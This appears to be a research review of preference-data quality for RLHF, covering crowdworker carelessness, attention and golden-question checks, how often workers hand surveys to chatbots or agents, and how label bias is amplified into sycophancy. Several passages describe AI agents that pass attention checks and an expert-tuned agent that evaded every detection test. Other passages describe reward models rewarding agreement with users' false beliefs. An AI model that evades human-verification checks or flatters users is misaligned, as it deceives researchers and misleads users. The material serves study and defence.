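The rating works only if customers reject bad work. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (2026) explains that academic researchers are usually expected to pay everyone who finishes a study, even if their answers are poor, so careless workers can keep excellent records. In the $3 task, the rejection rate would then be close to zero, and skimming would pay nearly the full $36 an hour. Shimoni and Axelrod cite earlier research in which almost all unfiltered MTurk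 workers had a rating of 95% or more, which would mean the usual threshold excluded hardly anyone.

In Kay's study, 61% of the group with high approval rates failed at least one of three standard checks for carelessness, compared with 47% of the unfiltered group. A stricter threshold may not have helped much either. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) required a rating above 98% on both MTurk and Prolific, but 41% of its MTurk participants still came from closely related internet addresses, which may mean that they were working together. None of its Prolific participants had closely related addresses.

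Amazon's "Masters" qualification, which Anthropic required for its early preference data, seems to have been more useful. Amazon awarded it based on its own monitoring of workers' performance. Shimoni and Axelrod tested 1,331 American MTurk workers between May and September 2024 and found that Masters almost never missed an attention check and answered reworded questions consistently. Workers with a 95% approval rate did badly on both measures, as did those with no qualification. However, the main and replication experiments together included only 112 Masters, and Trenge and Griffith, in *Master Turkers*, found the opposite, that Masters gave less reliable answers on two established questionnaires. Shimoni and Axelrod's design is more convincing because it compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones. If their finding is right, requiring Masters probably protected Anthropic's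 data from the least reliable MTurk workers.

CloudResearch tried to replace the approval rating by testing workers itself. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company assessed about 165,000 MTurk workers and blocked about 65,000 of them. Several of the researchers work for CloudResearch. Buyers who went directly to MTurk did not benefit from the block list.

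### Attention checks

The simplest attention check is a bogus statement that no honest reader would agree with. Other checks give an instruction, such as "choose strongly disagree for this item". Instructions hidden in a longer passage are harder to spot. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection*, many more people failed the instruction check than failed the two bogus-statement checks.

Passing attention checks is weak evidence of care. In the same study, MTurk workers passed an average of 2.28 out of three checks, and Qualtrics panellists passed 2.36. But on a separate scale of 0 to 44 that detects improbable answers, the MTurk workers averaged 20.8 and the Qualtrics panellists 4.2.

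Kay also tested whether ordinary screening could fix the MTurk data. The screening removed people who answered faster than two seconds per question, gave the same answer to more than half the survey's questions in a row, or failed at least two of four instruction checks. This excluded nearly half of the unfiltered group, yet 18 of the 27 contradictory pairs were still positively correlated. Among the workers with high approval rates, it excluded almost two-thirds, and seven pairs were still positively correlated.

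CloudResearch says that some participants see the same checks so often that they can pass them easily, even if they don't otherwise give good answers. Workers may also pay more attention to questions that might earn them money. In Kay's data, MTurk workers tended to answer both statements in a contradictory pair alike, except when the pair was about being a Democrat or a Republican. Kay suspects that some workers took more care with this pair because they thought their answers might qualify them for future studies, but these were also the only statements with capitalised words.

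Checks built into the task are harder to learn. In *Ensuring Data Quality in Online Experiments*, Roth recommends asking participants about something they could know only from doing the experiment, such as the range of payoffs they had seen. According to *Data Quality Hub*, some researchers now also ask people to type numbers shown in a short video, and record whether they type or paste their written answers. These methods give better evidence that a person is present, but someone can type an answer by hand without having thought about the question. AI agents can pass nearly all conventional checks, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*.

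Screening can also change who remains in the sample. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* covers 13,053 people surveyed in 2022 and 2023. Samples with demographic quotas resembled the population more closely, but their members were often less attentive, possibly because far more of them answered on phones. Two attention checks near the start improved the quality of the answers without making the samples less representative. This is reassuring about light screening, but it doesn't justify screening that removes two-thirds of a group.

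Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers*, blame poor data on researchers who use these sites without the necessary expertise. They have a point about poorly designed studies, but Kay's questionnaire worked well on two other sites, so its design can't fully explain the poor results on MTurk. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, suggest a practical compromise in which researchers first run a short study open to many people and then invite only those who did well to the main one. This also gives participants a reason to take care in the first study.

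### Repeated and hidden questions in preference data

Preference data is harder to check than a survey because two careful people can disagree about which answer is better, so comparing annotators' choices with an expert's is unreliable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *How Humans Help LLMs* to check instead whether each annotator's choices are consistent with one another.

One way to check attention is to show annotators the same two answers again an hour later, in reverse order. Someone who clicks at random will often contradict their first choice, and someone who always picks the answer on the left will contradict it every time. The check will miss an annotator who always picks the longer answer, because their choices will be consistent. Honest annotators may also change their minds when two answers are about equally good, so a strict rule would punish some of them for being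 unsure.

Another method is to hide "golden questions", comparisons with a clear right answer, among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who receives a bonus for doing well enough on them. An annotator who knows that the test is accurate can relax until their work is only just good enough, and luck still affects results that close to the pass mark. In the model, the randomness in who gets the bonus therefore shrinks only slightly faster than one over the square root of the number of golden questions, so four times as many questions cut it by slightly more than half. If the annotator's effort were fixed safely above the pass mark, a few more questions would make a wrong verdict extremely unlikely. The paper recommends using at least a few tens of golden questions.

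The same team ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, who each chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were test questions, and everyone could earn a bonus worth half the basic fee by getting both right. Half the participants got golden questions that looked like the rest, while the others got test questions that included instructions on which answer to select. Participants who passed the golden questions got 92.2% of the other seven comparisons right, and those who failed got 81.1%. In the group given instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

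The disguised questions seem to separate careful from careless annotators somewhat better, though with 45 people in each group the difference could easily be chance. Everyone was offered a bonus, so we can't tell from this experiment whether bonuses make people more careful. Golden questions have to be easy, or their answers would be open to dispute, so an annotator could get all of them right and still guess whenever a comparison was close.

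### Time limits and lost projects at data vendors

Data vendors can train annotators and watch them for months, which should discourage carelessness. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes in unusual detail how one project did this. During training, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, and the project removed anyone who failed two. Later, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices in writing. The project dropped more than 350 people who failed several checks.

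Short time estimates can undo some of this. Many vendors give annotators an estimated time for each task, and in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers given estimates said they were often too short to do the task accurately. If a vendor pays $15 an hour but only for an estimated ten minutes, an annotator who takes 20 minutes to do the task properly earns $7.50 an hour. That annotator has the same reason to rush as someone paid by the task on MTurk.

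In the same survey, 87% of respondents said they were regularly assigned tasks without adequate training. They also complained of unpaid training time, unclear evaluation standards and losing access to work. Because respondents chose to take part, these figures may overstate how common the problems are, but such conditions still weaken the incentive to work carefully. People who aren't paid to study long instructions have a reason to skim them, and people who don't know how their work is graded can't tell whether extra care will help. The threat of losing a project is also much weaker if it may end next week however well they work.

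Liu and colleagues' paper on golden questions quotes a worker who blamed other annotators rather than the vendors. The worker claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier and complained that "people tried to cheat and scam the system". Vendors need to remove such people, but doing so without a clear explanation may convince honest annotators that their own jobs are equally insecure.

### Could annotators' moods bias the data?

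An annotator who is exhausted or upset may read every word, pass every check and still choose differently than they would on a better day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that this could bias preference data in a consistent direction. They define a rater's state as the person's emotions, attention and self-control while working. They hypothesise that annotators under prolonged strain come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and postpone advice.

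They illustrate the idea with invented numbers. Suppose annotators under strain make 20% of the comparisons, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If annotators would otherwise split evenly, 53% of all comparisons will favour that answer. Collecting more data under the same conditions won't remove the extra three points, so a reward model could learn to favour comforting answers.

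Shared working conditions would make the bias harder to measure. If annotators work in groups of 200 and their choices within each group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 annotators provide about as much statistical information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured that correlation among people who produce preference data.

Researchers and journalists have documented serious psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, and psychologists have found that people's moods affect their judgments of other things. Strain might therefore change which chatbot answers annotators prefer, but there is no direct evidence that it does, or of how many annotators work under it. It is also unclear how often the same people both label abuse and compare answers, though some comparisons contain distressing material themselves.

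Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that annotators will increasingly prefer unconditional validation as they see more disturbing content, but only companies with private records of annotators' work can test it. Outsiders can test whether chatbots are especially validating when users are in distress and close to normal on neutral questions. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because a company might have trained its chatbot to do this on purpose. A developer with timestamps and annotator IDs could learn much more by checking whether each person's choices drift during a long session, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions.

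## How many annotators let a language model answer for them?

Published estimates of how often online workers use AI to do their tasks range from 1% of submissions on Prolific to 84% of respondents to one survey on MTurk. Much of the spread comes from whether researchers counted people or answers, and whether they looked at a single writing task or every kind of study. The sites they recruited from also differ greatly in quality.

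### Pasting, consulting and delegating

Suppose annotators have to compare the two answers about ibuprofen and explain their choice in writing. One picks an answer and pastes in an explanation from ChatGPT. Another asks ChatGPT about children's doses, reads the reply and then decides. A third sets up an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser by itself, and lets it read the task, choose an answer and submit it.

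The first annotator may still have made their own choice, even though the explanation isn't theirs. The second may choose more accurately than they would have alone, which is a problem only if the developer wanted their unaided opinion. The agent's choice involves no human judgment.

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, describe these uses as a continuum from partial help to full delegation. They also point out that AI can affect people who never use it, because someone who suspects their partner in an online experiment is a chatbot may cooperate or reveal less.

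Most studies measure pasting because it leaves traces. Even when researchers detect it, they usually can't tell whether the chatbot wrote the answer or only edited the worker's own.

### The 2023 summaries

The best-known estimate comes from a very small study, with 46 summaries by 44 workers. Around 1 June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid MTurk workers $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words. They chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so their estimate is probably near the high end for crowdwork at the time.

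Ready-made AI detectors worked badly on these texts. GPTZero, for example, detected only six of ten summaries that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier on human-written summaries from a study published in 2019 and on 320 summaries that ChatGPT had written from the same instructions. In tests on summaries it had not seen, the classifier was right 99% of the time.

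The classifier rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be AI-written. Counting only those with a probability of at least 98% lowered the number to 15 (33%). The often-quoted range of 33–46% comes from these two figures, but the sample was so small that their confidence intervals together span 20% to 61%.

The team also recorded keystrokes. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written. Workers pasted some text into the other 41, but often it was phrases from the abstract, so pasting alone would have been a poor test of language model use.

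Four to six weeks later, 161 workers on Prolific did the same task. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025) reports that the classifier flagged 33.3% of their summaries. In a second experiment, with 720 workers, the estimate was 27.6% for those who faced no restrictions. Prolific's better screening evidently did not prevent AI use on this task.

### From a flagged rate to an estimate

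A detector misses some AI-written answers and wrongly flags some human ones, so the share it flags is not the share that used AI. Two error rates are enough to correct it. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written answers that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human answers that it leaves alone. Then:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 30% of answers, the estimate is 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%. If 333 of 1,000 answers came from a chatbot, the detector would catch about 267 of them and wrongly flag about 33 of the 667 human ones, for a total of 300, or 30%. In the Prolific follow-up, a similar correction raised the estimate from 33.3% to 35.4%.

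False alarms matter much more when AI use is rare. If the same detector flagged 5% of answers, the estimated share of AI-written answers would be zero, because it would flag that many even if everyone had written their own. Prolific says that its check for AI-written text has a false-positive rate of 0.6% and that 98.7% of its flags are correct. The 98.7% figure depends on how much of the text in the company's tests was AI-written. In a study where a chatbot wrote 1% of the answers, a check that caught all of them would produce ten correct flags and about six false ones per 1,000 answers. Only 63% of its flags would then be correct.

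The formula also assumes that the detector makes the same mistakes in the field as in testing. Chatbot text that workers have lightly edited may be harder to detect than the unedited samples in a test. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) notes that survey answers are often just a few words long, while most detectors are meant for longer texts. It also found that a person's whole set of answers can reveal AI use as well as the individual answers.

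### Asking people and recording their typing

Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed about 800 people on Prolific in 2024, and 34% said they had used a language model to answer open-ended survey questions. According to Zulkey (2024), writing for Stanford's business school, about a quarter did so sometimes and fewer than one in ten very often. The 34% is the share of people who had done this at all, so it doesn't mean that AI wrote a third of the answers.

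Self-reports also miss many people who use AI, though they catch some whom other methods miss. In the second Prolific experiment with summaries, 31 people showed strong signs of AI use, but only 11 of them admitted it. Another 31 people admitted using AI although neither those signs nor the classifier had flagged them.

Keystroke records give firmer evidence about individuals. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) analysed three studies with 928 Prolific participants, run between May and July 2025. The researchers flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer, then checked by hand whether the person could have typed it. About 9% had submitted text that they apparently had not typed, despite measures to deter them. The method cannot identify the source of the text, so some of it may have come from a website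 or another person rather than a chatbot.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) uses data from a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, collected in July and August 2025. Xu and Malkin suspected participants of using AI if they both copied text from the survey and pasted in text from outside it, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. They suspected 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on MTurk. The difference is too large to be chance, though some of the MTurk participants may have been working together.

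Xu and Malkin recruited 150 people on Prolific across three versions of the survey, and none of them admitted using AI. On MTurk, only 39% admitted it, even though the survey promised that the answer would not affect their pay.

### What chat logs show

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, along with records of 712,930 submissions those workers made between December 2022 and February 2026. Where a worker had messaged ChatGPT during a task, a language model judged whether the reply supplied any part of the answer. It judged that this was so in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00%, and the rate did not rise measurably over that period. The count includes studies that allowed AI.

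The language model will have made some mistakes, but correcting them could not raise the estimated rate of ChatGPT use by much, because workers sent ChatGPT a message of any kind during only 1.76% of their submissions. The larger uncertainty is about other chatbots. Three-quarters of these workers used them more than once a month, and the team did not have those logs. People willing to donate their chat histories may also be unusually honest. But the study left out people who rarely use ChatGPT, which should push the estimate up.

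About 68% of the 408 workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once. This is compatible with 1% of submissions being assisted because the workers had made about 1,750 submissions each, on average. Twenty-one people made 64% of the assisted submissions, or more than 200 each.

In July 2026 the team also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. Of those asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. Others reported only how many statements on a list were true of them, which kept each person's answer about AI use hidden. That method gave 14%. Both figures look too low. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of those had used it in a study, as in the logs, the share of all workers would be at least 43%. The comparison is rough because the people in the logs were experienced workers and a single wrong label could count someone as a user. Many people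 may also have forgotten one occasion among hundreds of studies.

| Workers and date | Task | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk, June 2023 | Summarising an abstract | Summaries flagged by a classifier | 33–46% |
| Prolific, mid-2023 | Summarising an abstract | Summaries flagged by a classifier | 33%, or 35% corrected |
| Prolific, 2024 | Open-ended survey questions | People who said they had used AI | 34% |
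| Prolific, May–July 2025 | Three studies with written answers | People who had apparently not typed their text | 9% |
| Prolific, July–August 2025 | Survey about drones | People who pasted suspiciously or admitted AI use | 8% |
| MTurk, July–August 2025 | Survey about drones | People who pasted suspiciously or admitted AI use | 84% |
| Prolific, July 2026 | Any study | People who said they had ever used AI | 11% |
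| Prolific, 2022–2026 | Any study | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% |

The log study is the best evidence of how much AI is used across Prolific as a whole. It is consistent with the finding that about a third of summaries came from chatbots in 2023, because workers can use AI heavily on a few tasks and hardly at all on most.

### Agents that take surveys alone

In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that answered surveys in the character of an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks (Westwood 2025, *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*). The trials did not measure how many agents were taking surveys, and Westwood acknowledged that "we lack a precise metric of the scope of the problem".

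*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a Prolific-funded comparison of ten platforms, reports that an automated check flagged 11–16% of responses on MTurk and no more than 1% on any other platform. In testing, the check had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch. The flagged responses were poor and inconsistent, whereas chatbots did better than people on nearly all the same measures. Andrew Gordon, the study's lead author and a Prolific employee, concludes that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots.

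Gordon and four colleagues also answered Westwood directly in *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026). They argue that an agent can pass a quiz far more easily than it can stay on a managed panel, where it would need an identity that passes verification, a credible history and behaviour that doesn't resemble that of other fake accounts. They also complain that Westwood withheld the agent's code. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. Gordon works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise it.

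Westwood's main objection to the Prolific study is likewise that outsiders can't inspect its detection tool. Both sides are right to want more openness, although publishing either the agent or the detector could help people cheat. The claim that agents can pass attention checks no longer depends on Westwood's code, because Prolific's own tests support it. Prolific now tells researchers that attention checks are no defence against AI.

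The claim that agents are rare also has some independent support. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests were useless because many people failed them. The researchers kept five, which checked for signs such as inhuman typing and following instructions visible only to a machine. Every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one of the five, but so did 2.4% of the people.

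On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, about 4% of respondents on Prolific and 40% on MTurk were agents. The Prolific figure is not statistically distinguishable from the in-person one. Some of those who failed were probably people pasting text, which may explain why these rates are higher than in the Prolific-funded study. The true rates could be higher if some agents work alongside a person, since the tests caught one such combination only two-thirds of the time.

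Zhang and colleagues also gave an expert full knowledge of the tests and let them refine an agent against the survey. The finished agent escaped detection every time, but it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Anyone using it to earn money would lose money at those prices, though cheaper models could change that.

Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, read the same results as evidence that agents "are already corrupting information systems". That describes MTurk reasonably well but Prolific poorly. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, calls the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" on the platforms that researchers actually use, though he accepts that the capability is real and will improve. Prolific has an obvious interest in describing the threat as mostly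 hypothetical, but for now the independent evidence mostly supports that description.

Odd data can easily be mistaken for the work of AI agents, as a smaller dispute shows. Van der Stigchel and colleagues cited unusual response times when they suggested that bots had entered one of their Prolific datasets. Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) that unusual response times don't imply bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted the point about their data in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but maintained that online behavioral studies are vulnerable.

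### What reduces AI use

The Prolific experiment with 720 workers compared nine combinations of requests and obstacles. Some workers got a direct request not to use AI, some got an indirect request to use their own words, and some got neither. The team also showed some workers the abstract as an image and disabled copying and pasting for others. A direct request and an image together cut the estimated rate of AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. The indirect request made no measurable difference.

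These measures have drawbacks. Workers who had been told directly not to use AI kept fewer of the abstract's key terms in their summaries. Disabling paste also removes one of the best signs of AI use. When Xu and Malkin disabled it on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to have used AI, and 29.4% gave worthless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. About one in seven sent no keystroke data, which suggests they had tampered with the survey page.

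On Prolific, Xu and Malkin asked 50 people to promise not to use AI, and none showed signs of using it, compared with four of 50 people who weren't asked. The groups were too small for the difference to mean much, but a request is easy to add and also deters some AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents on the version that asked for human answers only. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude each refused in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30. Newer agents may behave differently.

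Combining several tests is safer than relying on one. In a Prolific pilot by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted something. The researchers then blocked pasting and added two kinds of bot check and a hidden instruction to write "hazelnut". Sixteen people in the main study wrote the word, but only two of them had a suspicious bot-check score. Prolific advises against hidden text, partly because people who use dark mode or assistive technology may see it. Zhang and colleagues found hidden instructions useful when combined with other tests, and the instructions raised few false alarms among the people they tested in person.

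Enforcement is the weakest part of the system. In the chat-log study, researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, about the same share as for unassisted ones. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions where the instructions had clearly banned AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay. All 60 were paid. Because a few people account for most of the AI use, the team recommends tracking workers across studies instead of judging each answer separately. Excluding the 21 heaviest users would have cut the rate of AI use from 1.0% to 0.4%, although a platform would first have to identify them.

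Many researchers are unsure what to do when crowdworkers use AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use. Of those 44, 57% had excluded the affected answers and 39% had rejected submissions, but 30% had taken no action against the workers. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.

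The researchers who had noticed AI use had detected it most often by writing style and unusually fast completion. Speed is an unreliable sign. In Xu and Malkin's data, suspected AI users were slower, with a median of about ten minutes compared with about six for everyone else, though that difference could be chance. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably separate human from AI-assisted text in such studies. Their respondents worried most about whether results would still be valid, and some expected people to move towards checking what AI has written.

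### Comparisons and data vendors

None of these rates applies directly to preference data. Writing a 100-word summary takes several minutes, and a chatbot does it in seconds. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so an annotator who doesn't care can click at random faster than they can consult a chatbot. Two findings suggest that some people use a chatbot for the writing and click carelessly through the rest. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question that the leading chatbots all answered correctly, compared with 91% of other respondents. In the keystroke study, people who had apparently not typed their text also gave less consistent answers on rating scales.

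An annotator has more reason to consult a chatbot when the two answers are long or technical, or when the project requires a written explanation. The chat logs show that people have used ChatGPT for similar tasks. Of the 1% of submissions that involved ChatGPT, about 53% included a choice, a rating or another fixed type of answer, and 55% included something subjective or personal, such as a preference or an evaluation. But Sehgal and colleagues do not report how often people used it when comparing two chatbot answers.

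AI use is also harder to detect when annotators answer by clicking, because they produce no text for a classifier to examine and don't need to paste anything. Prolific's check for AI-written text covers only open-ended questions.

How well a chatbot can do the work also depends on the task. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight short tasks that economists use to measure effort. Average accuracy ranged from 25% on small sudoku puzzles to 100% on addition, and the models cost a small fraction of what a person would earn. Developers already openly use language models to compare two answers, so a chatbot can easily do that task.

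All of these studies recruited people through marketplaces, research panels or survey companies, so they do not measure AI use by annotators at data vendors such as Scale AI or Mercor. The prospect of losing months of work should discourage AI use there, as it does carelessness. However, AI use in the chat logs was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and vendor work is often both. Tight time limits also make a chatbot more tempting. The undetectable agent that Zhang and colleagues tested cost about $17 an hour to run. That would be a bad deal for someone taking surveys, but a specialist earning $50 an hour could profit from it if it could do the work and get past the vendor's controls.

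The older preference datasets probably don't have this problem, because OpenAI collected the comparisons for InstructGPT, and Anthropic those for its early assistant, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

### Why AI makes the answers more alike

Chatbot answers can spoil the data even when they are better than the workers' own. In the Prolific study of summaries, those that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40% of the abstract's key terms, compared with 31% for the human ones. They were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of homogeneity, compared with 27.1%. They would have suited a researcher who only wanted good summaries, but misled one studying how people summarise, because they showed how ChatGPT does it.

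Xu and Malkin saw the same pattern when they asked people how drone operators should handle people's data. Suspected AI answers typically covered four themes and human answers only one, yet the AI answers were more alike. About 30% of the human answers included a request to delete the data, compared with 11% of the suspected AI answers. If more people had used a chatbot, this request, the one they expressed most plainly, would have been harder to see.

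AI use can also shift a survey's average results. At the end of their survey, Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people they surveyed in person. When they removed the MTurk respondents who had failed the AI tests, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

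In preference data, the same effect could make annotators look more reliable. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer answer A and 40 prefer B. Two annotators picked at random will agree about 52% of the time. Now suppose 30% of each group, 18 people who prefer A and 12 who prefer B, follow a chatbot that always picks A. The split becomes 72 to 28, and agreement rises to about 60%. A vendor that judges quality by inter-annotator agreement would see an improvement, even though the data would no longer include the views of the 12 people who prefer B.

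## How do careless or inconsistent answers affect the trained model?

Random clicks weaken what a reward model learns, but a shortcut that enough annotators share can reverse it.

### From choices to rewards

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for predicting the winner of a paired comparison. It gives each answer a reward, r, and turns the difference between two rewards into the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

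chance that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula predicts the annotators' choices as well as possible. The gap between two rewards then equals the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. If 90% of people prefer A, the gap is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20.

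Now suppose 20% of the labels are random clicks. The other 80% still favour A nine times out of ten, so A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of comparisons. The reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52, but A still gets the higher reward, as it would at any rate of random clicking below 100%.

Random clicks shrink strong preferences the most. If a fifth of clicks are random, a 60% preference appears in the data as 58%, and a 99% preference as 89%. Reward models typically turn these percentages into score gaps using log-odds, so the first gap keeps about four-fifths of its size and the second less than half. A reward model trained on this data will therefore underestimate how much worse a terrible answer is than a good one. Collecting more data of the same quality makes the ranking more certain, but it doesn't restore the size of the gap.

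A shared habit is more dangerous than random mistakes. Suppose a share s of annotators always picks the longer answer, and 60% of the others prefer the shorter one. The shorter answer then wins 0.6 × (1 − s) of the comparisons, which is less than half once s exceeds one sixth. If 17 in 100 annotators use this shortcut, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and collecting more comparisons doesn't correct it.

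| Careful annotators who prefer the shorter answer | Its wins if 20% of annotators click at random | Its wins if 20% always pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 48% |
| 75% | 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 82% | 72% |
| 99% | 89% | 79% |

Preferences are easiest to reverse when careful annotators are almost evenly split. If 90% of them preferred the shorter answer, about 44% of the workforce would have to pick the longer one out of habit to reverse the majority.

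Annotators can share habits for reasons other than laziness. Lambert also lists prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer influences the choice too much. The effect of strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose would work the same way. Checking whether annotators agree would not remove it, because people under the same conditions would tend to make the same error.

### How training enlarges a small bias

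A chatbot does not reproduce its annotators' choices in proportion. Training pushes it towards answers with high rewards, while a penalty keeps it from moving too far from the original model. In an idealised version of this process, the trained model's chance of giving an answer is proportional to:

original chance × e^(β × reward)

Suppose 20% of annotators always pick the longer answer and 60% of the rest prefer the shorter one. The longer answer wins 52% of comparisons, so its reward is only 0.08 higher. The effect on the chatbot depends on β, which is how strongly training pushes it toward higher-reward answers. If the chatbot originally gave long answers half the time, it will do so 52% of the time when β is 1, 69% when β is 10 and 98% when β is 50.

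Developers can also generate several answers and keep the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. If the answers differed only in length, picking the best of four would select a long one 94% of the time, however small the gap in reward. Real answers differ in many other ways, so the effect would be weaker.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a chatbot more sycophantic. If training pushes only weakly toward higher reward, the chatbot agrees with users' false beliefs more often whenever agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. The change is largest when the original model is undecided between agreeing and correcting, and small when it almost never agrees with a false belief.

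Random clicks don't change which answer wins more often within each pair, but they can reverse the average across pairs by weakening the strongest judgments. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairs and lose 99% of the time in a tenth. Their average log-odds of winning are −0.09, slightly in favour of correction, because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. If 20% of clicks are random, the average becomes +0.08, in favour of agreement.

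To test whether real reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection made the chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

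This is good evidence that optimisation enlarges a bias in the reward, but weaker evidence that annotators caused the bias, because the experiment did not trace the rewards back to individual choices. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the same person writes the prompt and compares the answers, since an annotator who holds a false belief may reward the chatbot for sharing it. Lambert credits John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, with also raising the question of who should compare the answers. Giving the two jobs to different people would make long conversations hard to collect, because each turn depends on the answer chosen before it.

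### Experiments with damaged labels

Researchers usually test how well training tolerates bad data by damaging a dataset on purpose. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), the researchers replaced a quarter of a reward model's training labels at random. The model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a test of whether it prefers the better of two answers, which was close to its score without the damage. It scored 0.757 with half the labels random and 0.532, about as well as guessing, with all of them random. These results are less surprising given that a random label is right about half the time, so randomizing half the labels makes only about a quarter of them wrong.

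The reward model also performed well under what *Beyond Binary Preferences* calls "systematic shift" noise. The name suggests that this noise moves ratings along the scale in one direction. If so, it doesn't favour any particular kind of answer, and the result doesn't contradict the lesson about shared habits. A shared habit of choosing long or flattering answers does favour particular kinds of answer, so the reward model can learn that preference.

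The standard test of how well a training method tolerates bad labels simulates only random errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes it as swapping the winner and loser in a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs. This is harsher than random clicking at the same rate. If 90% of labels favor one answer, swapping 20% of the labels lowers that to 74%, the same as replacing 40% of them with random clicks. Because the test spreads errors evenly, a training method could pass it and still be just as vulnerable to a preference for long answers.

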